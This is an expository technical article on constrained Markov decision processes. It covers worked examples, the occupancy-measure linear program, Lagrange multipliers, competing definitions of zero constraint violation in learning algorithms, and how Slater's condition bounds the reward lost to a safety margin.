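# Near-optimal reward with zero constraint violation in constrained Markov decision processes

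## Constrained Markov decision processes and the question

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which the decision-maker maximizes a long-run total reward while ensuring that one or more other long-run totals each reach a fixed level. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has only the reward. CMDPs suit problems whose requirements are hard to combine into a single score. For example, a wireless sensor network has to deliver data within an average power budget, and a self-driving car's software has to balance speed against safety.

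A decision-maker who knows how the system responds to each action can find the best policy that satisfies the constraint by solving a linear program. In 2021, two research groups asked whether an algorithm that has to learn those responses from data can still come within a small error ε of the best reward without violating the constraint at all.

### The model

The ordinary process comes first. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the system is in a state s from a finite set, the decision-maker picks an action a, and the next state s′ occurs with probability P(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities are the dynamics. Each choice earns a reward r(s,a), usually a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, so the total over an endless run cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A policy π gives the probability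 of each action in each state. Its expected return is

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution ρ.

A CMDP adds a second signal c(s,a), whose expected return C(π) has the same definition with c in place of r, and a threshold b. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≥ b.

A policy π is feasible if C(π) ≥ b. R* is the largest reward return among feasible policies, and a policy is ε-optimal if its reward return is at least R* − ε.

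*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses this form, in which more of c is better. Many papers on safety instead set an upper limit on total cost. The two conventions are interchangeable. In an episode of H steps with costs between 0 and 1, a total cost of at most τ is the same as a total of (1 − cost) of at least H − τ. With several constraints, each has its own signal and threshold, but one constraint is enough to show the problem.

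### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. With even one constraint, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives about the smallest possible example.

There are two states, left and right. In the left state the decision-maker can stay, which earns 0 on both signals, or go right, which earns a reward of 1 but a constraint signal of −1. The right state has one action, staying, which earns 1 on both. Take γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, set the threshold at b = 0, and let the process start on the left with probability 3/4. (The post keeps this probability general; 3/4 makes the arithmetic easy.) The only thing to choose is p, the probability of staying when on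 the left, and

R = 1 − 3p/4, C = 3p/4 − 1/2.

| Probability p of staying | Reward return | Constraint return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (always go right) | 1 | −1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 (always stay) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Always going right is infeasible. Always staying is the only feasible deterministic policy, and it earns 1/4. The best feasible policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 1/2, twice as much. The best value of p depends on where the process is likely to start, so no policy is best from every start. The best feasible policy earns twice as much as always staying whenever the probability of starting on the left is above 1/2, but the difference grows as that probability falls towards 1/2. The best feasible policy then earns nearly 1, while always staying earns about 1/2, the least that any policy can earn.

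Little randomising is needed, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, such a policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. For long-run averages instead of discounted sums, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that K constraints never require randomising in more than K states, provided the dynamics satisfy a certain condition.

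### The linear program

The return is an awkward, nonlinear function of the policy. It becomes linear after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the normalised, discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to one. Writing Σₛₐ for the sum over all pairs, we get (1−γ)R(π) = Σₛₐ x(s,a) r(s,a), and likewise for C with c in place of r. Both returns are now weighted sums of the same unknowns. The CMDP becomes this program, with one variable x(s,a) for each pair:

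maximise Σₛₐ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σₛₐ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≥ (1−γ) b,

Σₐ x(s′,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′,

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The equations in the third line are the flow equations. On the left stands the frequency of being in s′. On the right stand the two ways of getting there: starting there, or arriving from the previous step, which costs one factor of γ. Adding the equations over all s′ gives Σₛₐ x(s,a) = 1, so the program needs no separate condition for that. Every policy satisfies the flow equations, and conversely every nonnegative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, which one recovers by

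π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′),

with any choice of action in states of frequency zero. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, write the same program with normalised returns and a threshold of zero, which amounts to replacing c by c − (1−γ)b.

The recovery formula also shows that policies with memory can do no better than memoryless ones. Applying the formula to the occupancy measure of any policy, however much of the past it uses, gives a memoryless policy. The state frequencies of both policies solve the same system of linear equations, which has one equation per state and, because γ is below 1, only one solution. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure and the same returns.

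In the two-state example, the program's variables are u for staying on the left, v for going right, and w for staying on the right. The flow equations are u + v = 3/4 and w = 1/4. The objective is v + w and the constraint is w − v ≥ 0. The solution is v = 1/4 and u = 1/2, and the recovery formula gives a staying probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, as before. All three variables are positive, one more than the number of states. In general, a corner solution of the program has at most one positive variable per visited state, plus one for the constraint, and this gives the bound on randomising.

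With known dynamics, reward and constraint satisfaction do not conflict. Given the true P, r, c and b, a solver returns a policy with R(π) = R* and C(π) ≥ b, up to rounding error, even if only one policy is feasible. If no policy is feasible, the solver reports that. All the difficulty of achieving near-optimal reward with zero violation comes from having to learn P.

### The Lagrangian

Many learning algorithms take a second classical route, which replaces the constraint with a price. The Lagrangian is

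L(π,λ) = R(π) + λ (C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of constraint return. With λ fixed, the best policy is the solution of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r + λc, for which standard planning methods exist. If C(π) falls short of b, raising λ drives L down without limit. If C(π) ≥ b, the lowest value of L over all λ is R(π) itself. Maximising that lowest value over policies therefore gives back the constrained problem.

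The optimal multiplier λ* measures how fast the best reward falls as the threshold rises. In the two-state example, raising the threshold from 0 to g, for any g up to 1/4, lowers the best reward from 1/2 to 1/2 − g, so λ* = 1.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why it is not enough to fix λ at λ* and solve the resulting ordinary problem. In the example, at λ = 1, going right earns 1 − 1 = 0 and staying earns 0, so every p ties for best, including p = 0, which misses the threshold by 1/2. At any lower λ the planner always goes right, and at any higher λ it always stays, so no λ singles out 2/3. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited.

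Algorithms that use multipliers avoid this problem by adjusting λ repeatedly and combining the resulting policies. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture policy, which draws one of those policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. In the example, drawing "always stay" with probability 2/3 and "always go right" with probability 1/3 achieves exactly the optimum, although one of the two policies is infeasible.

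### Two ways to learn the dynamics

Research on learning CMDPs uses two main settings.

The easier setting assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. The learner can draw N samples for every pair, estimate P from the observed frequencies, and plan with the estimate. The sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices for the returned policy to meet the target with probability at least 1−δ, for some small δ. Without constraints, the best possible sample complexity with S states and A actions is about SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

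In the other setting, the learner has no simulator and must learn by acting in the environment. It runs K episodes of H steps each, usually without discounting. It chooses a policy πₖ before episode k and then observes one trajectory, which gives information only about the states that πₖ reached. The usual measure of performance is regret, the sum over episodes of R* − R(πₖ). If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K and drops below ε after about 1/ε² episodes, so √K regret and 1/ε² samples express the same rate of learning.

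An infeasible policy can earn more than R*, and each episode in which it does so reduces the regret. In the example, always going right earns 1, while the best feasible value is 1/2. Low regret is therefore meaningful only together with a bound on the constraint violations.

The settings also differ in which violations matter in practice. With a simulator, only the policy the learner returns will run in the world. In episodic learning, the policies that gather the data also run in the world, and any of them can fall short of the threshold.

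### The question as posed in 2021

By 2021, several algorithms for unknown CMDPs had proven guarantees, but nearly all of them allowed some error in both the reward and the constraint. Some returned an ε-optimal policy that might miss the threshold by about ε. Others had regret and total violation both of order √K, so the average violation shrinks as learning goes on but the total can keep growing.

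Bai and colleagues objected that even a small violation could be catastrophic in power systems or autonomous driving. They asked whether a learner without prior knowledge of the transition probabilities can achieve zero constraint violation while keeping the optimal rate of convergence for the reward. They knew of one algorithm that already achieved zero violation, Triple-Q, by Wei, Liu and Ying, but its sample complexity grew as 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁵ is ten billion, while 1/ε² is ten thousand. In a later paper, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) converted the published guarantees to a common form, and in their table Triple-Q's guarantee also includes a factor of 1/(1−γ)^18.5. The comparison is a little unfair because Triple-Q learns without a simulator, whereas Bai and colleagues assume one. Bai,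 Bedi and colleagues also restated the question for rewards and constraints that are concave functions of the occupancy measure.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) poses an "open theoretical question" about episodic learning. Can an algorithm keep its regret over K episodes at order √K, up to logarithmic factors, while guaranteeing with arbitrarily high probability that the constraint violation is zero, or stays below a constant however many episodes there are? Zero violation here means that the policy run in every episode has a constraint return that reaches the threshold. The closest earlier result in the paper's comparison achieved zero violation, but it assumed known transition probabilities, and its regret grew faster, as the three-quarter power of the running time.

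The two questions are similar and easy to confuse. Bai and colleagues ask about the final policy, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues ask about every policy used during learning. A guarantee for every policy is clearly harder to obtain.

### Why the boundary is the difficulty

Allowing a small shortfall in reward but no constraint violation is more than a minor change from allowing a little of both, because optimal policies usually satisfy the constraint with little or no room to spare.

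*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, restated here in terms of a minimum constraint return b. If some policy is feasible but every policy that maximises reward without regard to the constraint is infeasible, then every optimal policy of the CMDP has C(π) = b exactly. Suppose instead that an optimal policy π had C(π) > b, and let π° be an unconstrained maximiser, so C(π°) < b. The reward of π° is strictly higher than that of π, since otherwise π would be a feasible unconstrained maximiser. Because the flow equations are linear, mixing the two occupancy measures with a small weight on π° gives the occupancy measure of another policy. That policy has a higher reward than π and, if the weight is small enough, a constraint return of at least b, which contradicts the optimality of π.

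If some unconstrained maximiser is feasible, the constraint does not reduce the maximum reward. Otherwise, the optimal feasible policy lies on the boundary of the feasible set.

What this means for a learner shows up in the two-state example after a small change. Put a new first state in front, with a single action that earns nothing and leads to the left state with probability β, otherwise to the right. The episode now has two steps and no discounting. The true β is 3/4, but the learner has only an estimate β̂ from samples. If it plans as though the estimate were exact, it chooses the staying probability 2 − 1/β̂, and the true constraint return of that policy works out as

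C = 1 − β/β̂.

This is below the threshold of zero whenever β̂ is smaller than β, which happens about half the time. The typical shortfall is around 0.006 after 10,000 samples and around 0.0006 after a million, so more data makes the violation smaller but not rarer. A learner allowed a violation of ε would have succeeded long before, but one allowed no violation still outputs an infeasible policy about half the time. The violation does not show up as low reward either, because the infeasible policies are exactly those that earn more than R*.

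Fan and colleagues draw a different practical lesson from the same theorem. Their method moves a policy towards the constraint boundary from either side to gain as much reward as possible. That makes sense if reward is the main concern and a slight violation is tolerable. For exact feasibility, the natural remedy is to aim somewhat above b, so that estimation error cannot carry the true return below it, and accept some loss of reward. In the example, each unit of return above b reduces reward by 1, so aiming 0.01 too high loses only 0.01 in reward. Nothing so far rules out CMDPs in which this rate of loss is enormous, or in which no policy can exceed b.

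The answer to the 2021 question is now known to be yes, provided that some policy exceeds the threshold. If ζ is the largest amount by which a policy can exceed it, a learner can return an ε-optimal policy with no violation, using a number of samples that grows as 1/ζ². Vaswani and colleagues proved this for learning with a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proved it for learning in episodes. For the case where every episode has to reach the threshold, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on regret that match up to logarithmic factors, also assuming that the learner already knows one policy that exceeds the threshold.

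## What counts as zero constraint violation

Papers use "zero constraint violation" for guarantees of quite different strength. The guarantees differ in whether they allow some violation, whether they hold in nearly every run of the learning algorithm or only on average over runs, which of the learner's policies they cover, and whether they apply to a policy's expected return or to every trajectory.

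A problem with one step is enough to show most of this. The decision-maker chooses between a risky action, with reward 1 and constraint signal 0, and a safe action, with reward 0 and constraint signal 1. The threshold is b = 1/2. A policy is then just the probability p of taking the risky action, and

R = p, C = 1 − p.

The best feasible policy is the even mixture, p = 1/2, so R* = 1/2.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

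Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two targets for the policy π̂ that a learner returns. Both require R(π̂) ≥ R* − ε. Relaxed feasibility also requires C(π̂) ≥ b − ε, while strict feasibility requires C(π̂) ≥ b. With ε = 0.1 in the example, any p from 0.4 to 0.6 meets the relaxed target, but only p from 0.4 to 0.5 meets the strict one.

Three papers use "ε-optimal" for policies that may be infeasible. Li, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, call a policy "ε-optimal" if its reward is within ε of the best and its constraint shortfalls sum to at most ε. Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, use the same definition, but with the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls in place of the sum. Bai and colleagues also apply the term to both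 reward and constraint when they describe their algorithm without its safety margin (the amount by which an algorithm raises the threshold above b to allow for its own errors).

How much violation an allowance of ε permits also depends on how returns are scaled, but zero violation is the same on every scale. Bai and colleagues use normalised returns, so with γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01 on their scale is a shortfall of 1 in the ordinary discounted return.

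A strictly feasible policy is also feasible in the relaxed sense. Running an algorithm for the relaxed problem with the threshold b + ε produces a strictly feasible policy, but the reward guarantee is then relative to the best policy for that higher threshold.

### On average over runs, or in nearly every run

The policy a learner returns is random because it depends on random samples. Bai and colleagues' zero-violation theorem guarantees that the constraint holds on average over runs of the algorithm, meaning E[C(π̂)] ≥ b, where the expectation is over the samples. The theorem's reward guarantee is also an average. Vaswani and colleagues prove that a single run meets both conditions of strict feasibility with probability at least 1 − 4δ, for any δ chosen in advance.

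A learner can satisfy an average guarantee and still return an infeasible policy in most runs. Suppose that a learner in the one-step example returns p = 0.51 in 98% of runs and p = 0 in the other 2%. Its average constraint return is 0.98 × 0.49 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.5002, and its average reward is 0.4998. On average it has zero violation and near-optimal reward, but the policy it returns is infeasible in 98% of runs. Bai and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this behavior, though there is no particular reason to think that their algorithm behaves this way.

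The probability guarantee also does not imply the average one. A learner that returns p = 1/2 in 99% of runs and p = 1 in the rest satisfies the constraint with probability 0.99, but its average constraint return is only 0.495. If the constraint signal is never negative, the average falls short by at most δb, where δ is the probability of failure, so a slightly higher threshold closes the gap.

Satisfying the constraint with high probability requires a larger safety margin than satisfying it on average. In the earlier two-step example, where the learner plans with an estimate of β from 10,000 samples, a margin of about 0.00003 brings the average constraint return up to the threshold, since errors in the two directions nearly cancel. But the returned policy is infeasible in almost half of all runs. Making it feasible in 99% of runs requires a margin of about 0.013, roughly 400 times as large.

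### The final policy, the total, or every policy played

A learner without a simulator plays one policy per episode, π₁, …, π_K. The shortfall of episode k is b − C(πₖ), which is negative when C(πₖ) exceeds the threshold b.

The simplest measure adds up the shortfalls with their signs. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define violation in this way, and their claim of zero violation for Triple-Q means that

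Σₖ (b − C(πₖ)) ≤ 0.

Triple-Q provably achieves zero constraint violation, both in expectation and with high probability, if the number of episodes K is large enough. With two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a policy that exceeds the threshold by 0.1, the guarantee applies only when K is more than 10³², though Triple-Q may well need far fewer episodes.

In a signed sum, safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. If a learner in the one-step example alternates between p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, its policies alternately miss the threshold by 0.1 and exceed it by 0.1. After 1,000 episodes the shortfalls add up to 500 × 0.1 − 500 × 0.1 = 0, although 500 of the policies were infeasible. Regret, the other usual measure, is also zero, because the rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 average to R*.

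Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta call the effect "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. They add that the usual multiplier-based algorithms do oscillate around the optimum, so the cancellations are not just an artefact of the proofs.

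However, the signed sum is at most zero exactly when the uniform mixture of all K policies is feasible, because the return of a mixture policy is the average of the returns of its components. Wei and colleagues' theorem can therefore count as a guarantee about a final policy, and the comparison with Bai and colleagues' result depends on reading it this way. The usual conversion from regret to samples turns Triple-Q's regret of order K^(4/5) into the 1/ε⁵ in that comparison.

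To rule out cancellation, one counts the shortfalls alone. The positive violation is

Σₖ [b − C(πₖ)]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For the alternating learner it is 500 × 0.1 = 50 after 1,000 episodes, and it keeps growing in proportion to K. Müller and colleagues call this quantity strong regret, and the signed sum weak regret. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, adopt the positive version for the same reason, that policies alternating around the threshold by equal margins can violate it in a constant fraction of episodes at a total of zero.

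A bound on the positive violation implies the same bound on the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold, as *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) also notes. Even a bound on the positive violation does not guarantee safety in each episode. A positive violation of order √K, say 1,000 after a million episodes, could come from a shortfall of 0.001 in every episode or 0.1 in 10,000 of them. Every policy is guaranteed to have been feasible only if the positive violation is exactly zero.

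That is the standard Liu and colleagues set for zero violation:

Pr( C(πₖ) ≥ b for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The single δ covers the whole learning process. If each episode instead had its own 1% chance of using an infeasible policy, we would expect about ten such policies in 1,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues prove the whole-process guarantee for a learner that knows a strictly feasible policy from the start.

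Their weaker target, bounded violation, is for a learner that knows of no such policy. It requires [Σₖ (b − C(πₖ))]₊ to stay below a constant. The bracket encloses the whole sum, so safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones. The alternating learner meets this target because its signed sum never exceeds 0.1.

### In expectation, or on every trajectory

The definitions so far all use C(π), an average over the trajectories that a policy might produce. A learner that played the even mixture in every episode of the one-step example would have zero violation by all of them, because C = 1/2 = b each time. But half of the even mixture's trajectories have a constraint return of 1, and the other half have a constraint return of 0, which is below the threshold. If every trajectory has to reach 1/2, the only allowed policy is to always take the safe action, and the best reward falls from 1/2 to 0.

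G denotes the discounted sum of the constraint signal along one trajectory, so C(π) is the expected value of G. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call the requirement that Pr(G ≥ b) = 1 an almost sure cumulative constraint. It is one of seven formulations they compare in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The stricter requirement does not always reduce reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move right ends the accumulation. With a constraint signal of −1 per unit of damage, b = −5 and no discounting, a policy that goes left five times and then right earns 5 and never does more than 5 damage. The paper's optimal policy under the expected constraint goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It also averages 5 reward and 5 damage, but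 about a third of its trajectories exceed 5 damage and about 2% exceed 20. This second policy needs no memory, and the occupancy measure shows that memory never helps under an expected constraint. The first policy needs memory to count its moves and so keep damage within 5 on every trajectory.

A constraint on probability lies between the two. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists constraints that limit the chance of a bad total, written here as Pr(G < b) ≤ α. With α = 0.1, the one-step problem allows p up to 0.1. Such a constraint limits how often a trajectory falls short but not by how much, so it does not imply C(π) ≥ b. For example, if G equals b on 95% of trajectories and 0 on the rest, the policy satisfies the constraint at α = 0.05, but its expected return is only 0.95b.

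Sometimes an expected constraint does control single trajectories. Suppose the signal is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones, over H undiscounted steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is then H − C(π), and the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most that number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state with an expected constraint that is easier to handle. A feasible policy enters an unsafe state on at most 1% of trajectories if b = H − 0.01, and on none if b = H. But C(π) cannot exceed H, so no policy is strictly feasible when b = H, and all the positive results described so far require a strictly feasible policy.

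For some applications, a good total on each trajectory is not enough. A drone that comes too close to an obstacle is unsafe even if it kept ample distance a minute earlier. An instantaneous constraint therefore requires c(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ d at every step with probability one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this as significantly harder to handle than a cumulative constraint and notes that practitioners often enforce it with a safety filter outside the learner. Wachi and colleagues' list also includes a weaker version that bounds only the expected signal at each step, so individual trajectories can still violate the bound. The even mixture satisfies this version with d = 1/2.

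### Which guarantees imply which

If a single policy keeps the signal at or above d at each of H undiscounted steps on every trajectory, and dH ≥ b, then every trajectory has a total of at least b. If every trajectory has a total of at least b, the expected return is also at least b. A policy whose expected return is at least b also meets the relaxed target, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

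A sequence of policies has zero positive violation exactly when the policy in every episode is feasible. The signed sum of violations is then at most zero, which is equivalent to the uniform mixture of the policies being feasible. The last policy is also feasible. A signed sum of zero does not guarantee this, because the alternating learner may stop on its infeasible policy.

The guarantees cannot all be placed in a single ranking because they constrain different things. A learner can be feasible in every episode in Liu and colleagues' sense while half of its trajectories fall below b. A learner with a simulator might return a policy that is safe on every trajectory, but this would imply nothing about the policies it would have played had it learned by acting. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines both requirements, with constraints that hold almost surely even during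 training.

In the table, π̂ is the policy that the learner returns, πₖ the policy it plays in episode k, and π any one policy.

| Notion | Formula | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed feasibility | C(π̂) ≥ b − ε | A shortfall of up to ε in every run |
| Strict feasibility on average over runs | E[C(π̂)] ≥ b | An infeasible policy in most runs, if the others make up for it |
| Strict feasibility with high probability | Pr(C(π̂) ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ | A shortfall of any size in a fraction δ of runs |
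| Zero signed violation | Σₖ (b − C(πₖ)) ≤ 0 | Infeasible episodes that safer ones offset |
| Bounded violation | [Σₖ (b − C(πₖ))]₊ ≤ a constant, for all K | The same offsetting, plus a fixed total excess of shortfalls |
| Positive violation of order √K | Σₖ [b − C(πₖ)]₊ ≤ constant × √K | Many small shortfalls or a few large ones, with a vanishing average |
| Feasibility in every episode | Pr(C(πₖ) ≥ b for all k) ≥ 1 − δ | Single trajectories below b; with probability δ, infeasible policies |
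| Limited chance of a bad trajectory | Pr(G < b) ≤ α under π | A shortfall of any size on a fraction α of trajectories |
| Every trajectory | Pr(G ≥ b) = 1 under π | Single bad steps that better steps offset |
| Every step of every trajectory | Pr(c(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ d for all t) = 1 under π | No bad step under π, but any behaviour under other policies during learning |

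## Slater's condition and the reward lost to a safety margin

A safety margin Δ raises the constraint threshold from b to b + Δ, and the reward lost depends on how far a policy's constraint value can exceed b.

### Room above the threshold

The slack of a policy π is C(π) − b, and a policy with positive slack is strictly feasible. (The name is easy to confuse with strict feasibility, the learner's target, which a policy with zero slack already meets.) Slater's condition, which comes from convex optimisation, is that a strictly feasible policy exists. Vaswani and colleagues define the Slater constant as the largest slack of any policy:

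ζ = max_π C(π) − b.

Slater's condition holds exactly when ζ > 0. With known dynamics, computing ζ only requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process with c as the reward. In the two-state example, ζ = 1/4, which is the slack of the policy that always stays.

A threshold of b + Δ is feasible exactly when Δ ≤ ζ, so ζ is also the largest possible safety margin. Slater's condition requires only that some policy satisfy the constraint with slack, and the optimal policy usually has no slack, however large ζ is.

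### The mixing argument

Write R*(Δ) for the largest reward return among policies with C(π) ≥ b + Δ, so that R*(0) = R*. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original threshold, let σ be a policy with slack ζ, and take Δ between 0 and ζ. Consider the mixture policy that follows σ with probability Δ/ζ and π* with probability 1 − Δ/ζ. Its constraint return is

(1 − Δ/ζ) C(π*) + (Δ/ζ) C(σ) ≥ (1 − Δ/ζ) b + (Δ/ζ)(b + ζ) = b + Δ,

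so it reaches the raised threshold. Its reward return is R* − (Δ/ζ)(R* − R(σ)). The best policy for the raised threshold earns at least that much, and therefore

R* − R*(Δ) ≤ (Δ/ζ)(R* − R(σ)) ≤ (Δ/ζ) · 1/(1−γ).

The last step holds because reward returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). A margin of Δ therefore reduces the reward by at most a fraction Δ/ζ of its range.

Bai and colleagues prove the bound this way, but they mix occupancy measures, which gives a single memoryless policy with the same returns. With their normalised returns, the bound is Δ/ζ.

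Choosing Δ ≤ εζ(1−γ) is enough to keep the loss below ε. Suppose γ = 0.99, so that returns run from 0 to 100, with ζ = 5 and ε = 1. The margin is then 0.05. The learner may be off by 1 in reward, but it has to estimate the constraint return to within about 0.05. Since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², which produces the factor of 1/ζ² in the sample complexity.

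### An example where the bound is exact

Consider a one-step problem with two actions. The good action has reward 1 and constraint signal exactly b. The safe action has reward 0 and constraint signal b + ζ. The best policy for the threshold b always takes the good action, so R* = 1.

A policy that takes the safe action with probability q has a constraint return of b + qζ and a reward of 1 − q. It needs q ≥ Δ/ζ to reach b + Δ, so the best reward falls from 1 to 1 − Δ/ζ. The loss is exactly Δ/ζ, so no general bound in terms of Δ, ζ and the reward range can be smaller.

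| Slater constant ζ | Margin Δ | Probability of the safe action | Reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that uses a margin of 0.01 loses a tenth of the reward when ζ = 0.1 and all of it when ζ = 0.01. To lose at most 0.05 when ζ = 0.1, it has to use a margin of 0.005 or less.

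The reward lost to a margin can be small even when ζ is small, because the mixing argument works with any strictly feasible policy, not just the one with the most slack. If π has slack ξ, a margin of Δ ≤ ξ reduces the reward by at most Δ(R* − R(π))/ξ. For example, adding a cautious action with reward 0.9 and constraint signal b + 0.05 leaves the Slater constant at ζ = 0.1. The decision-maker can now get a margin of 0.01 by taking the cautious action with probability 0.2, which loses 0.02 instead of 0.1.

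In the two-state example, the policy that always stays has slack 1/4 and earns 1/4 less than the optimum, so the safety margin reduces the reward by at most 1 per unit of margin, which is the true rate. A bound based only on ζ and the reward range would be 4 per unit.

The reward lost per unit of margin can rise as the margin grows, but it never falls. Averaging the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy that is feasible for the average threshold, so R*(Δ) is a concave function of Δ. With the cautious action available, reward falls by 2 per unit of margin up to a margin of 0.05. Beyond that, the decision-maker has to start using the safe action, and reward falls by 18 per unit.

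### The bound on the multiplier

The same ratio, reward difference over slack, limits the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed price λ, let

D(λ) = max_π [ R(π) + λ (C(π) − b) ]

be the best value that an unconstrained planner can reach. D(λ) is never below R*, because π* alone gives at least that much. Strong duality means that the smallest value of D over all λ ≥ 0 equals R*, and an optimal multiplier λ* is a price that achieves it.

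Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a short proof of the bound. The planner could always choose σ, so R* = D(λ*) ≥ R(σ) + λ*ζ. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R* − R(σ))/ζ ≤ 1/(ζ(1−γ)).

The bound on the multiplier λ* is the same as the bound on the reward lost per unit of margin, and each argument can be derived from the other. With the multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R*, so a policy with C(π) ≥ b + Δ earns at most R* − λ*Δ, a loss of at least λ*Δ. By the mixing argument, the loss from the margin is at most Δ(R* − R(σ))/ζ, so λ* ≤ (R* − R(σ))/ζ.

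For the other direction, take Δ < ζ and let μ be an optimal multiplier for the raised threshold b + Δ. The original optimum π* misses that threshold by at most Δ, so its Lagrangian value there is at least R* − μΔ. That value cannot exceed R*(Δ), and so

R* − R*(Δ) ≤ μΔ.

σ has slack ζ − Δ relative to the raised threshold, so the multiplier bound becomes μ ≤ (R*(Δ) − R(σ))/(ζ − Δ). Substituting this and collecting terms gives R* − R*(Δ) ≤ (Δ/ζ)(R* − R(σ)), the same bound that mixing gives.

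The optimal multipliers depend on the threshold. In the problem with only the good and the safe action, D(λ) is the larger of 1 and λζ, so at threshold b every multiplier from 0 to 1/ζ is optimal. Lowering the threshold doesn't increase the optimal reward, because no action earns more than 1, while raising it reduces the optimal reward by 1/ζ per unit. If the threshold exceeds b by less than ζ, the only optimal multiplier is 1/ζ. When there are several optimal multipliers, the largest one gives the reward lost per unit of a small safety margin.

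Published bounds on the multiplier for the tightened problem often have an extra factor of 2, because σ has less slack there. Bai and colleagues allow a margin of at most half the assumed slack, which leaves the other half to bound the multiplier. Vaswani and colleagues work with estimated dynamics, so the half they give up must cover both the margin and the error in estimating C(σ). Their bound is 2(1+ω)/(ζ(1−γ)), where ω is the size of a small random perturbation they add to the rewards.

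An upper bound on λ* is useful because it limits what a policy can gain by violating the constraint. A policy that misses b by x earns at most R* + λ*x. Suppose that an algorithm charges a penalty of U per unit of shortfall, with U > λ*, and finds a policy whose penalised reward is at least R* − β. Then

R* − β ≤ R(π) − Ux ≤ R* + λ*x − Ux,

so x ≤ β/(U − λ*). With λ* = 10, U = 20 and β = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.001. Vaswani and colleagues use this step to turn a small error in the Lagrangian problem into a small violation. If U were below λ*, violating the constraint could pay more than the penalty costs.

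### What the condition adds in a finite problem

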